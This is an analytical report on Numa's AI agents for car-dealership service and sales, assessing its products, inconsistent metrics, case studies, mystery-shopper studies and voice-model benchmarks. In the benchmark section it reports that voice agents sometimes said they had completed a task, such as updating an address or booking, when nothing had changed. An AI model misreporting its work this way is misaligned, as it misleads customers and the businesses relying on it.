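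How much work this makes for a manager depends on what counts as a conversation. Roumeliotis cited 50 million data points from about 1,500 dealerships in 90 days, or about 370 a day at each. Numa's Ford page lists 254,140 scored "engagements" at just over 170 dealerships, also in 90 days, which is about 17 a day at each. The gap could arise because the first figure counts single messages and the second counts whole conversations. At the assumed error rates, 370 a day would produce about 52 alerts, while 17 a day would produce only two or three. A manager can follow up two or three alerts a day properly, but many would soon ignore them if they got 52.

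Errors matter more when the scores rank employees. Roumeliotis said dozens of dealerships show a live ranking of their service advisors on a television in the service department. He also said that negative sentiment is ten times as common at 5 p.m. as at 8 a.m., and that customers grow angrier when a repair takes more than a week. An advisor who works late or handles long repairs could therefore rank low without treating anyone badly.

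### Finding more work in old records

Opportunities searches a dealership's records for reasons to contact customers: repairs they turned down, open recalls, warranty work and cars they may be ready to trade in. It contacts the most promising customers first and books those who agree. Numa doesn't explain how it estimates who is promising.

For the F-150, the software finds an open recall and a coolant service that the owner declined in March, and shows both on the repair order. The recall repair fixes a defect at the manufacturer's expense, so the owner has good reason to want the reminder. The coolant service is a sale, and the DMS doesn't show whether another garage has done it since March, so the advisor should ask before recommending it again. Unprompted sales messages also face stricter legal rules than replies do.

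A shared record helps most with trade-ins, since a remark made to a service advisor may never reach sales. In Numa's example, the F-150's owner mentions trading it in, the record moves to the sales department, and the software books a test drive for Saturday. A related tool, the Service Advisor Agent, flags a likely trade-in while the repair order is still open. It also drafts the advisor's replies.

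### Scoring employees' calls, and what Ficus added

Call Intelligence records, transcribes, scores and summarizes staff calls, and flags moments when an employee missed a chance to sell something. Numa released it as an add-on, together with its Appointment Agent, on a platform for service communications, according to Auto Remarketing's *Numa unveils first AI agent platform and two new AI agents*.

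Ficus, which Numa bought in April, did similar work for sales. On its page about the purchase, Numa describes software that evaluates every sales call, identifies the skills a salesperson needs to improve and coaches with examples from the team's best calls. Ficus didn't sell an agent that talked to buyers. Its founder, Lucas Florence, joined Numa, which had until then worked mostly in service. Numa may also have learned from Ficus what a good sales call sounds like, which would have been useful for the sales agent it introduced the same year.

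Reviewing every call is fairer than judging a salesperson on the three or four that a manager happens to hear. But Numa also promises to show "precisely why deals close or stall", and recordings can't do that reliably. A buyer may disappear because a bank refused the loan or another dealer was $800 cheaper, and never mention either. On the podcast, Roumeliotis gave the example of a salesperson who books more test drives by replying faster and being friendlier. That may be the reason, but the same person may also get better leads. The manager has to find out before using the score to decide who needs coaching.

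### Warranty paperwork

Numa's warranty product is the hardest to assess. Grigera Naón reports that the platform handles routine warranty paperwork, and Roumeliotis told Fortune that people do this work poorly while an AI can do it "instantly". Yet Numa's homepage in late November listed a dozen products and agents, none for warranty claims. In July, Roumeliotis had said that submitting warranty claims would remain with the DMS.

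These statements are consistent if the agent prepares the claim and an employee submits it through the DMS. The agent would presumably take the customer's complaint, the technician's diagnosis and the parts used from the repair order and arrange them as the carmaker requires. That would be a good use of a language model as long as the information exists. If the technician never wrote down why the part failed, the agent has to ask, because inventing a plausible explanation would make the claim false. The dealership is still responsible for what it sends to the carmaker.

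### The sales agent

In 2024, Numa's assistant collected the main details of a sales inquiry and passed it to a suitable employee (SiliconANGLE, 2024). This year's agent, Numa for Sales, handles much more of the conversation itself. Numa's *The store closes. The selling doesn’t* includes a demonstration with invented names and prices.

At 8:42 p.m., a buyer calls about a gray Chevrolet Traverse that sold the day before. The buyer needs a third row, has a 2017 Equinox to trade in and can spend about $40,000. The agent checks 142 vehicles. Its closest match is a newer Traverse with 9,800 miles for $38,900, followed by a used Honda Pilot for $33,400. It rules out a $58,200 Tahoe as too expensive. The agent books a test drive for 10 a.m. the next day. The salesperson receives the call, both suggestions and the trade-in details, and the lead goes into the CRM.

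This is more useful to the buyer than a voicemail greeting, but it also gives the agent some influence over what people buy. The Traverse is a sensible first suggestion for someone who asked about a Traverse, but it costs $5,500 more than the Pilot, which Numa also lists as a fit. The agent works for the dealership, as a salesperson does, and a salesperson might well suggest the two in the same order.

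The agent can also create expectations that the staff have to meet. In a sample transcript, it offers to hold two cars until the next day, so someone has to make sure that nobody sells them before then. Numa says on its sales page that the agent values the trade-in, but on its Ford page only that it "captures" the details. The difference could matter a lot to the salesperson, because a customer who has heard a figure on the phone will probably expect to get it, even if the car has a dented door and bald tires.

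Numa's own guide to voice AI leaves trade-ins and vehicle purchases to people. The company doesn't directly address how this advice conflicts with its product, but it says buyers call at lunch, after closing time and on Sundays, and have arranged a test drive elsewhere by the time a salesperson calls back. Chris Thornton, chief executive of Ford's dealer marketing venture FordDirect, said in a press release on WardsAuto that nearly 40% of leads arrive outside traditional hours. At those times, the agent replaces an answering machine, so the guide's preference for a person doesn't apply.

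The explanation doesn't cover the whole product, because Numa also advertises an agent that answers "every sales call, day or night", including when a salesperson may be free to talk. People still handle the last part of the sale. The agent's conversations aim at a test drive or a meeting, and Numa doesn't advertise that it negotiates prices or arranges loans. Dealers can also set rules for when a call goes to a salesperson. A dealer who agrees with the guide could presumably use the agent only for calls that nobody answers, which is how Numa describes it to Ford dealers.

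### SocketTime and the "AI operating system"

In April, Numa called itself an AI platform for "customer operations". By July it was calling itself an "AI operating system", which Roumeliotis defined in Digital Dealer as software that watches the dealership in real time, understands what has to happen next and coordinates the work. Numa adopted this name before it owned software for running a workshop, which it acquired when it bought SocketTime at the end of August.

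SocketTime fills a large part of that gap. Service departments use it to schedule visits, write up cars, assign technicians, record inspections and prepare used cars for sale, according to Overby. Before SocketTime, Numa's agents mostly worked with conversations and whatever they could read in other companies' systems. With it, an agent could see at 12:40 that the F-150's technician is still busy with another truck, and warn the owner before the wait becomes a heat case. In August this was still a plan, according to Pulse 2.0. It would help only dealerships that run their workshop on SocketTime.

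Numa's agents depend on the DMS and the scheduler, while a dealership that switched Numa off could still repair cars and send bills. This is almost the reverse of a computer's operating system, which other programs need in order to run. In *The Dealership AI Operating System Is No Longer Optional* (Ginn), the company accepts that it won't replace the DMS, which keeps the accounts, payroll, regulatory records and parts inventory. Roumeliotis told Car Dealership Guy News that the software fits alongside the systems dealers already use. That is convenient for dealers, but it also makes Numa one more program among many. Ginn cites a Cox Automotive survey of 537 dealership leaders in which the average dealership had more than 40 programs.

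The name is more accurate if it means software that coordinates work between departments. Passing the F-150's owner from service to sales fits that meaning, as does sending a reminder to one manager after another until somebody deals with the problem. Ekho, a competitor, fairly describes Numa as an operating layer for customer operations, "anchored on the phone". Numa itself says in a summary of its business that it is strongest in service. Some of what Roumeliotis described in July goes further, such as software that puts together the terms of a car deal from the conversation with the buyer, but no product on Numa's homepage does that.

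### An AI chief operating officer?

When Numa announced its new funding, Popa quoted Roumeliotis as predicting that "in two years, every general manager will have an AI COO". A chief operating officer (COO) runs a company's daily business, including deciding how many people to employ, what they work on and which problems to spend money on. Numa's products give managers information for such decisions and carry out small, well-defined tasks such as booking a visit.

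Matt Sokolowski, COO of Numa customer Willis Auto Campus, said the software took over many inbound calls, which let the team spend more time proactively contacting customers.

Today's language models could probably draft a decent staffing plan from a dealership's call records, so the models may not be the main obstacle. An AI COO would also need access to payroll and accounts, most of which Numa leaves to the DMS, and permission to act on what it finds there. Reaching every dealership is also ambitious, since about 1,500 use Numa and Ford and Lincoln alone have more than 3,000. In its April release, Numa also set a bold target of helping dealers increase profitability by 300% by 2027.

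The "do it for me" button would be a modest step towards the forecast, because it would let an agent spend the dealership's money by offering an angry customer a discount. Before turning it on, a general manager would have to decide how much the agent can discount without approval and who checks the total each month.

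## How well do the agents work?

Numa publishes many performance figures but rarely defines them, and several contradict each other. Outside testers have called thousands of dealerships, some of which use AI agents, and researchers have tested the kind of voice models these agents run on, but neither group reports separate results for Numa.

### Numa's own figures

In October 2024, Numa said its agents had cut average response times from 23 hours to 13 minutes and raised repair-order sales per service advisor by more than 35%, according to PYMNTS's *Numa Obtains $32 Million to Drive AI-Powered Auto Dealer Platform*. Numa has since published several other versions of these figures. All the figures in the table come from Numa, including those that news outlets repeated.

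| Measure | Figure | Date | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 23 hours to 13 minutes | October 2024 | average, "response" undefined | PYMNTS |
| Response time | 24 hours to 20 minutes | April 2026 | none | Numa, press release |
| Response time | 23 hours to 24 minutes | November 2026 | replies at more than 240 GM stores | Popa |
| Response time | 23 hours to under 10 minutes | late 2026 | average, "response" undefined | Numa, homepage |
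| Response time | 5–45 minutes to under 2 minutes | undated | usual range before AI, and target | Numa, buyer's guide |
| Booking rate | 85% | April 2026 | none | Numa, press release |
| Booking rate | over 80% | late 2026 | none | Numa, homepage |
| Booking rate | 25–40% to 40–60% | undated | share of calls handled, before AI and target | Numa, buyer's guide |
| Volume | over 20 million | early 2025 | calls answered | Numa, press release |
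| Volume | over 150 million | late 2026 | calls handled | Numa, Ford page |
| Volume | over 1 billion | 2026 | calls handled | Numa, company summary |
| Volume | over 1 billion | late 2026 | calls, texts and chats | Numa, homepage |
| Heat cases resolved | 54% | April 2026 | "automatically" resolved | Numa, press release |
| Heat cases resolved | 70% | late 2026 | none | Numa, homepage |
| CSI | up 20 points | April 2026 | none | Numa, press release |
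| CSI | up 25% | late 2026 | average, on a page for Ford dealers | Numa, Ford page |

GM stores may be slower than Numa's other customers, which could explain some of the differences in response time. Figures of 24 minutes at GM stores and under 10 minutes overall can both be true. If every store counts equally, the other stores would need to average about seven minutes.

Numa reported a reply time of 13 minutes in 2024, 20 minutes in April 2026, and 13 minutes again in August. If it measured the same thing each time, replies got slower and then recovered within four months. More likely, it changed which stores or messages it counted, or kept an old number in its standard company description. Its homepage also still lists the 35% gain in repair-order sales per advisor, although Numa has more than twice as many customers as it did in 2024.

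It is also unclear what counts as a response. Numa says its AI picks up a missed call in under two seconds, so an average of 20 minutes must include something slower, probably messages that wait for an employee. An automatic text promising a reply might also count. On its Ford page, Numa promises that customers hear back "in seconds, not hours" and 100 times faster. A hundredth of 23 hours is about 14 minutes, which matches the 2024 figure but not the promise of seconds.

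A store's original response time matters even more. Going from 23 hours to 10 minutes cuts the wait by 99%. Going from 45 minutes, the slow end of the guide's usual range, to 10 minutes would cut it by 78%, and a store that already replies in five minutes would get slower.

The difference may arise partly because the 23 hours measures replies to voicemails, while the 5 to 45 minutes measures replies to ordinary inquiries. The guide describes a group of 30 stores whose median response time was 23 hours, "almost entirely driven by after-hours voicemails returned the next morning". But a voicemail left at 6 p.m. and returned at 8 a.m. has waited only 14 hours. Weekend messages could wait longer, such as 39 hours for one left at 5 p.m. on Saturday and returned at 8 a.m. on Monday, but they would raise the median much less than the average. For the median to reach 23 hours, employees must have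 taken most of the next day to return many of the calls, or left daytime messages unanswered overnight as well.

The volume figures are easier to reconcile. Going from 20 million calls in early 2025 to 150 million in late 2026 would take about 175 calls a day at each dealership, assuming Numa averaged 1,100 customers over those 22 months. That is a lot, but possible if Numa includes calls that employees answer. The billion figure almost certainly includes texts and chats, so the summary that describes them all as calls is wrong.

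Numa said in early 2025 that its agents had "rescued" more than 2.2 million service appointments, and it now reports more than four million booked. Appointments have less than doubled, while calls have grown more than sevenfold. The booking agent was new in early 2025, so the earlier count probably included appointments that employees made after the software caught a missed call. Numa hasn't said whether the newer count also includes them.

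For heat cases, the rise from 54% to 70% may be real progress. It may also be that the 70% figure, which is missing the word "automatically", includes cases solved by employees. Elsewhere on the same homepage, Numa gives 70% as the share of customers it retains after rescuing a heat case, which is different from the share of complaints resolved.

The press release presents a 20-point rise in customer satisfaction as a general result among dealerships using Numa. The figure matches the result of a single store, Tacoma CDJR, in Numa's list of case studies, though several stores may have gained 20 points. The 25% on the Ford page is a relative increase, so it can't be compared with the 20-point rise without the starting scores; the two are equal only for a store that started at 80.

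### One hundred calls and four booking rates

Different denominators could explain most of the gap between the booking rates, which looks like the worst contradiction in the table. Suppose the AI agent answers 100 calls to a service department. Fifteen callers hang up before saying what they want, 40 ask about a repair, a part or the opening hours, and 45 want an appointment. The agent passes five of those 45 to an employee because the job is complicated, and it books 34 of the remaining 40.

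| Bookings as a share of | Calculation | Booking rate |
|---|---|---|
| all calls | 34 ÷ 100 | 34% |
| calls in which the caller made a request | 34 ÷ 85 | 40% |
| callers who wanted an appointment | 34 ÷ 45 | 76% |
| appointment requests that stayed with the agent | 34 ÷ 40 | 85% |

The agent does the same work in every row. The second rate just reaches the guide's target of handling 40–60% of calls, and the fourth equals the 85% in the April release. If four of the 34 customers don't show up, 30 of the 100 calls lead to a visit.

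Roumeliotis's estimate that more than 40% of calls are about repair status supports this reading, because the agent then can't book appointments on 85% of all calls. If all the other callers wanted an appointment and the agent booked 85% of them, that would be 51% of all calls, in the middle of the guide's range.

But the last denominator also hides the most failures, because an agent could raise its rate by passing every difficult request to an employee, even if nobody picked up.

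If 85% of booking requests end in an appointment, four million appointments would come from about 4.7 million requests. That is 3% of the 150 million calls, far below the 40% in the example. Many of the 150 million calls may date from before the booking agent existed, and employees may have answered many others. Even so, the 85% rate seems to describe a small part of what the software handles.

Numa's guides also differ on how many calls need a person. The buyer's guide puts the share of calls the AI will pass to staff at 15–25%, while Hodges puts it at 20–40% for well-configured systems across the industry. These ranges overlap, and a store with many complaints or complicated repairs will pass on more calls.

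### Three dealership groups

Numa's case studies are more detailed than its averages. The most informative case is Willis, because Numa has published two accounts of it. Willis is the Iowa group whose chief operating officer praised the software in April.

In the April release, Matt Sokolowski said that two of the group's nine brands were above the national average for service satisfaction before it used Numa, and seven were by the end of the year, a gain of five. In Numa's *Willis Automotive transforms communication and delivers its best CSI year*, Ryan Carlstedt, who runs the group's service, parts and body-repair business, says that Willis beat the average on "four or five, maybe" in 2024 and on seven or eight in 2025, a gain of two to four. The two executives may have had different months in mind, since Sokolowski gave no date for his starting point.

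Comparing Willis with the national average accounts for any general rise in customer satisfaction in 2025. But the number of brands above average doesn't show much about the size of the change, because a brand that moves from slightly below average to slightly above it counts as much as one that rises from the bottom to the top.

Willis also launched Numa in all its stores at once, so there is no store without the software to compare them with. Other things changed as well. According to Numa's account, Carlstedt's campaign to "Make Work Fun Again" helped produce the good scores. The effect of happier employees would be hard to separate from that of the software, especially as the software may have made some of them happier.

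The survey comments are the strongest evidence in the Willis case. Before Numa, customers often complained about communication. Carlstedt says that customers who leave bad surveys now mention the car or the price. That change fits what the software does much better than a general rise in scores would. But the evidence depends on one executive's reading of the comments, and Numa published no count.

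Much of what Willis describes is Numa's AI redirecting calls rather than booking appointments by voice. When nobody can answer, it sends the caller to the online scheduler or turns the call into a text conversation. This ended the Monday-morning backlog of a hundred voicemails, which is a clear benefit, but it is little evidence of how well a voice agent would handle the same callers. Willis canceled an earlier AI phone system from another supplier after it did badly at the group's Nissan store, where customers kept asking for a person.

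Willis's labor sales to paying customers rose 8% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Carlstedt doesn't credit Numa alone, saying, "I don't know where it comes from other than AI and other things". The group discovered Numa at a trade show in New Orleans, probably in early 2025, so it may already have been using the software for part of that year's first quarter.

Gold Coast Cadillac claims a more impressive result, with much less evidence. Its general manager, Bill Camastro, says on Numa's homepage that the service department runs on Numa's agents and adds, "We've seen a 40% increase in profits." The quotation doesn't include a period or a starting figure, or make clear whether the profits are the service department's or the whole dealership's. It is good evidence that Camastro likes the product, but almost useless for judging the product's effect on profits.

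Fox Motors, a group with 43 locations, tried the software at three dealerships and was using it at ten when Numa published the case study. Its chief information officer, Yuriy Demidko, had already tested a rival voice agent that took about four minutes to book an appointment. Numa reports that complaints about poor communication disappeared within one week. A week is too short to establish this, since few customers will have finished a repair and answered a survey by then. Demidko also observed that managers could see within three hours how many calls went unanswered, which is more convincing because it requires no comparison with the past.

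### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

These cases compare a dealership before and after it started using the software. This method works well when the effect is large and immediate and nothing else could have caused it. If a store had a hundred voicemails every Monday and has almost none after switching on the software, the software is the obvious explanation. Profits and satisfaction scores also depend on many other things, such as prices, staffing, recalls and the weather, so changes in them are harder to attribute to the software.

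Dealers also tend to buy new software when things are going badly. A store that signs up after an unusually bad quarter will often improve in the next one, because such quarters are usually followed by more ordinary ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make the software look effective even if it didn't help.

The vendor also chooses which customers to write about. If the software had no effect on satisfaction, and each store's score moved up or down over a year by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 34 of 1,500 stores would still gain more than 10 points. Numa could fill its website with accurate success stories from these stores, so a handful of successes would be expected whether or not the software works.

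A dealer group could get a much better answer cheaply by drawing lots to decide which half of its stores get the software first, then comparing the two halves after six months. A single store could randomly send each missed call to the agent or to voicemail and count how many callers in each group come in for service within a month. None of the three cases did either. Fox could have run the first test, since it was adding stores gradually, but Numa's account compares the ten stores only with their own past results.

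### Calls from mystery shoppers

Pied Piper ranks dealerships using mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and record what happens. This avoids the problem of vendors choosing their best customers. Pied Piper (2025) tried to book service appointments by phone at 2,105 dealerships belonging to 26 large American groups. It scored each call from 0 to 100 on more than 30 measures and compared calls answered by AI with calls answered by people.

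| Pied Piper's 2025 phone study | Result |
|---|---|
| Calls the AI handled without an employee | 91% |
| Appointments booked at dealerships relying on AI | 86% |
| Appointments booked at dealerships relying on people | 90% |
| Transfers from AI to a person that failed | 56% |
| Average score when the AI handled the whole call | 72 |
| Average score when the AI transferred the call | 50 |
| Average score for all dealer groups | 64 |

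The AI was more pleasant to deal with than the average dealership but slightly less likely to produce an appointment. Failed transfers could account for the whole four-point gap in bookings. The AI couldn't handle 9% of calls, and 56% of those transfers failed, so about 5% of all callers didn't get through to a person.

The score of 72 overstates the AI's performance because it leaves out the hard calls that the AI couldn't handle. Including them lowers the average to about 70, or to about 67 if every failed transfer scores zero. Both are still above 64. But dealerships chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been better or worse run to begin with. Pied Piper also doesn't give the number of calls that AI answered, so readers can't tell whether a four-point gap might be due to chance.

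The 91% is higher than the 60–80% that Hodges gives for calls resolved without a person, probably because all of Pied Piper's callers wanted an appointment. Real callers also dispute bills and ask why a repair didn't fix their car.

The next year's study, Pied Piper's *MileOne Autogroup Ranked Highest in New 2026 Service Scheduling Effectiveness Omnichannel Study* (2026), covered 31 dealer groups with 4,163 phone or website requests. About one in three transfers from AI to a person failed, typically a minute and a half into the call or chat. This may be an improvement on the earlier study's 56%, though the new study included chats and more dealer groups. At that failure rate, a store whose AI passes on 20–40% of calls, as Hodges expects, would lose 7–13% of its callers at the handoff. Pied Piper says a dealership's own reports may show these failed handoffs as successes.

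Dealership websites, a simpler technology, averaged 71 points, compared with 61 for phone calls, Automotive News (2026) reported. The gap suggests that Willis's use of Numa to send some callers to the online scheduler is sensible for an oil change. It doesn't prove that everyone should book online, because customers often call about more complicated jobs.

Fox Motors did badly in both studies. In 2025, it was among the groups that offered an appointment in fewer than 80% of calls, and more than 15% of calls to it ended in a communication failure, such as endless hold or a phone menu with no way out. In 2026, it offered an appointment in fewer than 75% of calls. Its earliest openings were on average more than seven days away in 2025 and more than five days away in 2026.

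These results cast doubt on the case study's claim that communication problems were eliminated, but they don't show that Numa failed. Pied Piper doesn't name the software behind any call, and Numa may not have been running at every Fox store. A long wait for an appointment usually means that the workshop is full, which no phone agent can fix. Fox might have done even worse without the software. The results do show that a dealership group can be satisfied with Numa and still be hard to book with.

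For the 2026 study, Pied Piper made its requests during normal service hours, when employees are at work. Numa's agents should help most in the evening and on Sunday, when callers would otherwise reach voicemail and a booking rate of 86% would be a large improvement. The comparison with human staff is therefore too strict for a store that wants AI only on missed calls, but it is appropriate for one that wants AI to answer every call.

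Pied Piper's findings on sales are similar. Its *Infiniti Dealers Rank Highest in 2026 Web Lead Response Study* (2026) covered inquiries sent through 3,290 dealers' websites. Customers got what the firm considers a perfect response more than half the time, twice the rate of five years earlier, and the firm credits AI and automation for driving improvement. But when the AI needed a person's help, customers' questions were twice as likely to go unanswered. The study tested written inquiries, so it doesn't show how well an agent sells cars by phone.

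Pied Piper has its own commercial interest in dealers worrying about handoffs. *Independent Retail Performance & Customer Experience Monitoring* warns of "invisible failures" and offers dealers daily checks for $259 a month per location. The firm's findings in favor of AI partly go against that interest, which makes them a little more credible.

### How good are the voice models?

Laboratory tests can show why calls fail, because researchers know what the caller wanted and can inspect the records afterwards. Ray and colleagues, whose findings on interruptions came up earlier, also measured whether voice agents could complete 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In one, a caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up correct and the caller has heard the necessary information.

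The three voice models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing.

The researchers then added the difficulties one at a time to the shop tasks. Accents lowered success by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and similar behavior by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between models, from 18 points for xAI's to only one for Google's. A dealership in a town with many immigrants could therefore get much worse results than the store that recommended the product. The accents came from synthetic voices, so results with real speakers might differ.

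Two reviewers also examined 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, text models could do the task but most voice models couldn't, even with clear speech. In the other 48, most voice models could do the task with clear speech but not with noise, accents and interruptions. The reviewers blamed the agent for most failures and the simulated caller for the rest. Faulty reasoning was at least as common a cause as misheard words. The biggest obstacle was identifying the customer, since the agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything.

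The identification problem is easier for dealerships. Numa looks up the caller's number before the conversation starts, so a returning customer may not have to spell anything. A new customer will still have to, and some dealerships also demand the 17-character vehicle identification number, which Pied Piper lists among the common reasons phone callers end up without an appointment.

These scores are already out of date. Ray and colleagues reported that the best result on the test rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for an April 2026 model. Three of the four researchers work at Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, but they have published the tasks and code so others can check them.

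Newer models do better still. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its live ranking of speech models, uses a revised version of the test. Phonic 1 leads with 79.9%, ahead of a version of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5%. The revised test seems about as hard as the original, since OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 39% on it, compared with 35% under realistic conditions in the first study. The best voice models have therefore roughly doubled their success rate within a year and come close to GPT-5's success rate in writing.

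However, a dealer may not get the best model. One of OpenAI's smaller models, from October 2025, scored 15% in the same ranking. Numa hasn't said which models it uses, and its system is probably a cascade, a type of system that neither set of scores covers.

Simulated callers also differ from real ones. Those in the first study had perfect memories and more patience than most customers, and the company's software answered the agent instantly. A dealership's scheduling software can be slow, and a real caller may give up while waiting.

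Artificial Analysis has run a test with human callers that is closer to a dealership's work. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes how paid participants hold live conversations with two unidentified agents about the same assignment, then choose the agent they prefer. Fifteen of the assignments require an action, such as booking a new patient's dental appointment or ordering takeout. On these, the agent succeeds if it makes the correct final tool call.

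The best agent in August completed 94.7% of these assignments. A cascade of separate speech and language models from ElevenLabs completed 90.5%, so this design, which Numa probably uses, is no great handicap for simple jobs. The kind of job matters more. SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0 completes 94.8% of the assignments with human callers in the current ranking, but only 71.6% of the harder tasks with simulated callers. Booking an oil change is more like the simpler assignments, while a request that combines a recall repair with a disputed bill and a loan car is closer to the harder tasks.

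Even with a 95% success rate, an agent that takes 20 booking calls a day would get about one wrong every day. Agents would probably do worse with real callers than with the paid participants, because Artificial Analysis leaves out conversations in which the participant strayed from the assignment, and real callers often go off topic.

Participants didn't always prefer the agents that completed the most assignments. The favorite in August, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6%. *DuplexWorld* cites a similar finding from another benchmark, EVA-Bench, in which no system was good at both accuracy and conversation. The conflict seems to be fading, since Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Live completes 93.2% and is almost as popular as the August favorite in the current ranking.

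Artificial Analysis also found that some agents sounded as though they had completed a request when the final tool call had failed. So a satisfied caller or a friendly transcript is weak evidence that an appointment was booked. A dealer can check by taking a week of calls in which the agent confirmed an appointment and looking for each appointment in the scheduler.

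## What is Numa worth to a dealership and to its investors?

Service and parts bring in only 13.3% of an American dealership's sales, according to the National Automobile Dealers Association's *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America’s Franchised New-Car Dealerships*. But they often produce around half of its gross profit, according to Dealership Guy's *Missed appointments are costing dealerships major service revenue*. A dealer therefore loses far more profit on $1,000 of missed repairs than on $1,000 of missed car sales. Numa builds its sales pitch on this. In its August press release on WardsAuto, the company said that the average dealership loses an estimated $1.17 million in revenue a year from missed service calls.

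### Where the $1.17 million comes from

The number goes back to data on 2024 from about 600 dealerships that used Numa. The average service department missed 158 calls about appointments a month, according to CBT News' *Numa’s 2024 insights reveal $1.17M in lost revenue from missed service calls*. A store at the 75th percentile, which misses more calls than three-quarters of the others, missed 216. Numa valued each call at $450, the price of a typical repair order:

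216 × 12 × $450 = 2,592 × $450 ≈ $1.17 million

158 × 12 × $450 = 1,896 × $450 ≈ $853,000

The average loss in Numa's own data was $853,000, and $1.17 million was the loss at a store with an unusually bad phone problem. In early 2025, Numa said dealerships "can miss up to 216 appointments per month", and in a blog post it used both "on average" and "up to" in the same sentence. By August 2026, the higher figure was being described as the average. Even "up to" was wrong, since a quarter of the stores missed at least 216 appointments a month.

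All of these stores were also Numa customers. A dealership that answers nearly every call has little reason to buy the software, so the average for all dealerships is probably lower.

The $450 figure is reasonable, and perhaps a little low. NADA counted more than 270 million repair orders and $156 billion of service and parts sales in 2024, or about $578 an order. In 2025 the totals rose to 276 million orders and $164.6 billion, or $596 an order. Those totals include parts sold to other garages and work on the dealerships' own used cars, which don't come from customers booking by phone. NADA gives an average of $494 for orders that customers pay for.

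The number of lost orders is harder to accept. According to NADA, the average dealership wrote 1,354 repair orders a month in 2025, so losing 216 a month would mean losing about one for every six it writes. The average store has 16 technicians, who each complete about 1,000 orders a year, so it would need two or three more to handle the lost orders.

Numa's other estimates are even larger. The table compares them with the average store's service and parts sales, which NADA puts at $9.69 million a year. The larger ones come from Gatti's *How Much Revenue Is Your Dealership Losing to Unconverted Leads?* and Wanless's *How Much Does an AI Receptionist Cost for a Dealership*, both on Numa's site.

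| Missed calls | Share that become lost orders | Yearly loss | Share of average service and parts sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 a month, about appointments | all | $853,000 | 9% | CBT News |
| 216 a month, about appointments | all | $1.17 million | 12% | CBT News |
| 400 a week, about anything | 22.5% | $1.94 million | 20% | Wanless |
| 300 a week, about anything | 75% | $5.3 million | 55% | Gatti |
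| 400 a week, about anything | 75% | $6.5 million | 67% | Wanless |
| 500 a week, about anything | 75% | $8.8 million | 91% | Gatti |

If the last row were right, an average store could nearly double its service business by answering the phone. The three largest estimates assume that 75% of callers never try again and that each of them wanted a $450 repair. But by Roumeliotis's own estimate, more than 40% of callers are only checking on a repair to a car they have already left at the dealership.

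Wanless also describes a Honda store where Numa "rescued" 6,300 calls in 30 days. By the article's calculation, the store gained 2,520 orders worth $1.13 million that month if 40% of those calls led to a repair. That is nearly twice the total number of orders the average store writes in a month. The 6,300 calls came from 3,400 customers, so the calculation counts many customers more than once. The repeat calls also suggest that customers who don't get an answer call again more often than Numa assumes, though some may have called about different things.

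### From missed calls to profit

A missed call costs the dealership money only if the customer doesn't book some other way, would have turned up, and would have found a free slot in the workshop. Even then, the dealership loses only the profit on the repair rather than the whole bill.

The calculation below uses Numa's 2024 data, its assumption that a quarter of callers ring back, and its 20% no-show rate for service appointments. Service departments typically have margins of 45% to 55%, according to McKinsey's *Optimizing dealer profitability with a service center tune-up*, so the last row uses 50%. The 70% for workshop capacity is an assumption.

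| Step | Average store | Store at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment calls a year | 1,896 | 2,592 |
| Revenue at $450 each | $853,000 | $1,166,000 |
| After 25% ring back and book | $640,000 | $875,000 |
| After 20% of the rest fail to show up | $512,000 | $700,000 |
| If the workshop has room for 70% of those left | $358,000 | $490,000 |
| Gross profit at 50% | $179,000 | $245,000 |

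The average store would lose about $179,000 of gross profit a year, roughly a fifth of the revenue it first seemed to lose. If half the callers call back, the loss falls to $119,000. Either amount would pay for a few employees or a lot of software.

Capacity varies most from store to store. The best dealerships use at least 90% of their service-bay capacity, according to BriefGlance's *Dealerships Lose Service Market Share Despite Record Revenue Growth*. An average store that reached that level could take about 150 more orders a month, more than enough for the callers in the table. But each bay needs a technician, and many customers want the same few mornings. At Fox Motors, where mystery shoppers waited more than five days for an appointment, answering more calls might only lengthen the wait. In CBT News, Numa advises dealers to steer customers towards late afternoons and the end of the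 week, which costs nothing and might help such a store more than another phone agent.

The table could also understate the loss, because it counts only one repair per customer. Someone who goes to another garage may stay there for years and buy the next car elsewhere too. In 2025, 42% of Americans named a chain such as Jiffy Lube or Walmart as their main service provider, up from 20% in 2020, according to a consulting firm's survey that Fortune (2026) cites. Dealers have real competition for these customers, although their service sales still grew by 48% over the same five years. (The growth looks faster than it was because it starts from 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.)

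On its page for Ford dealers, Numa claims a much larger benefit of $1.2 million in "added profit per rooftop, per year". That is more than the revenue an average store supposedly loses to missed calls. At a 50% margin, earning that much would take $2.4 million of extra repairs, a quarter of the average store's service and parts sales. The page also labels the same number "revenue recaptured", which is more plausible, and the $1.2 million may be $1.17 million rounded up.

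Numa's totals also suggest that the figure is revenue. In early 2025, Numa said its agents had saved dealers more than $1 billion in repair orders, and the Ford page now lists more than $3 billion. If Numa had 1,100 customers on average in between, the extra $2 billion comes to about $1 million a store each year. At least the first billion seems to be an estimate rather than a sum of actual bills. Numa reported 2.2 million rescued appointments at the time, which at $450 each comes to $990 million. The total therefore probably includes customers who never came and others who would have called back.

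Gatti cites a group with several stores that attributed $1.5 million of additional service and parts revenue in 2025 to Numa's automatic follow-up. That total for the whole group is only slightly more than the amount advertised on the Ford page for a single store.

### What a dealer pays

Numa doesn't publish its prices, and the software review site G2 has none from the company. Wanless gives no price in an article about the cost of an AI receptionist, and instead advises dealers to consider the cost of missed calls, a comparison that suits a vendor.

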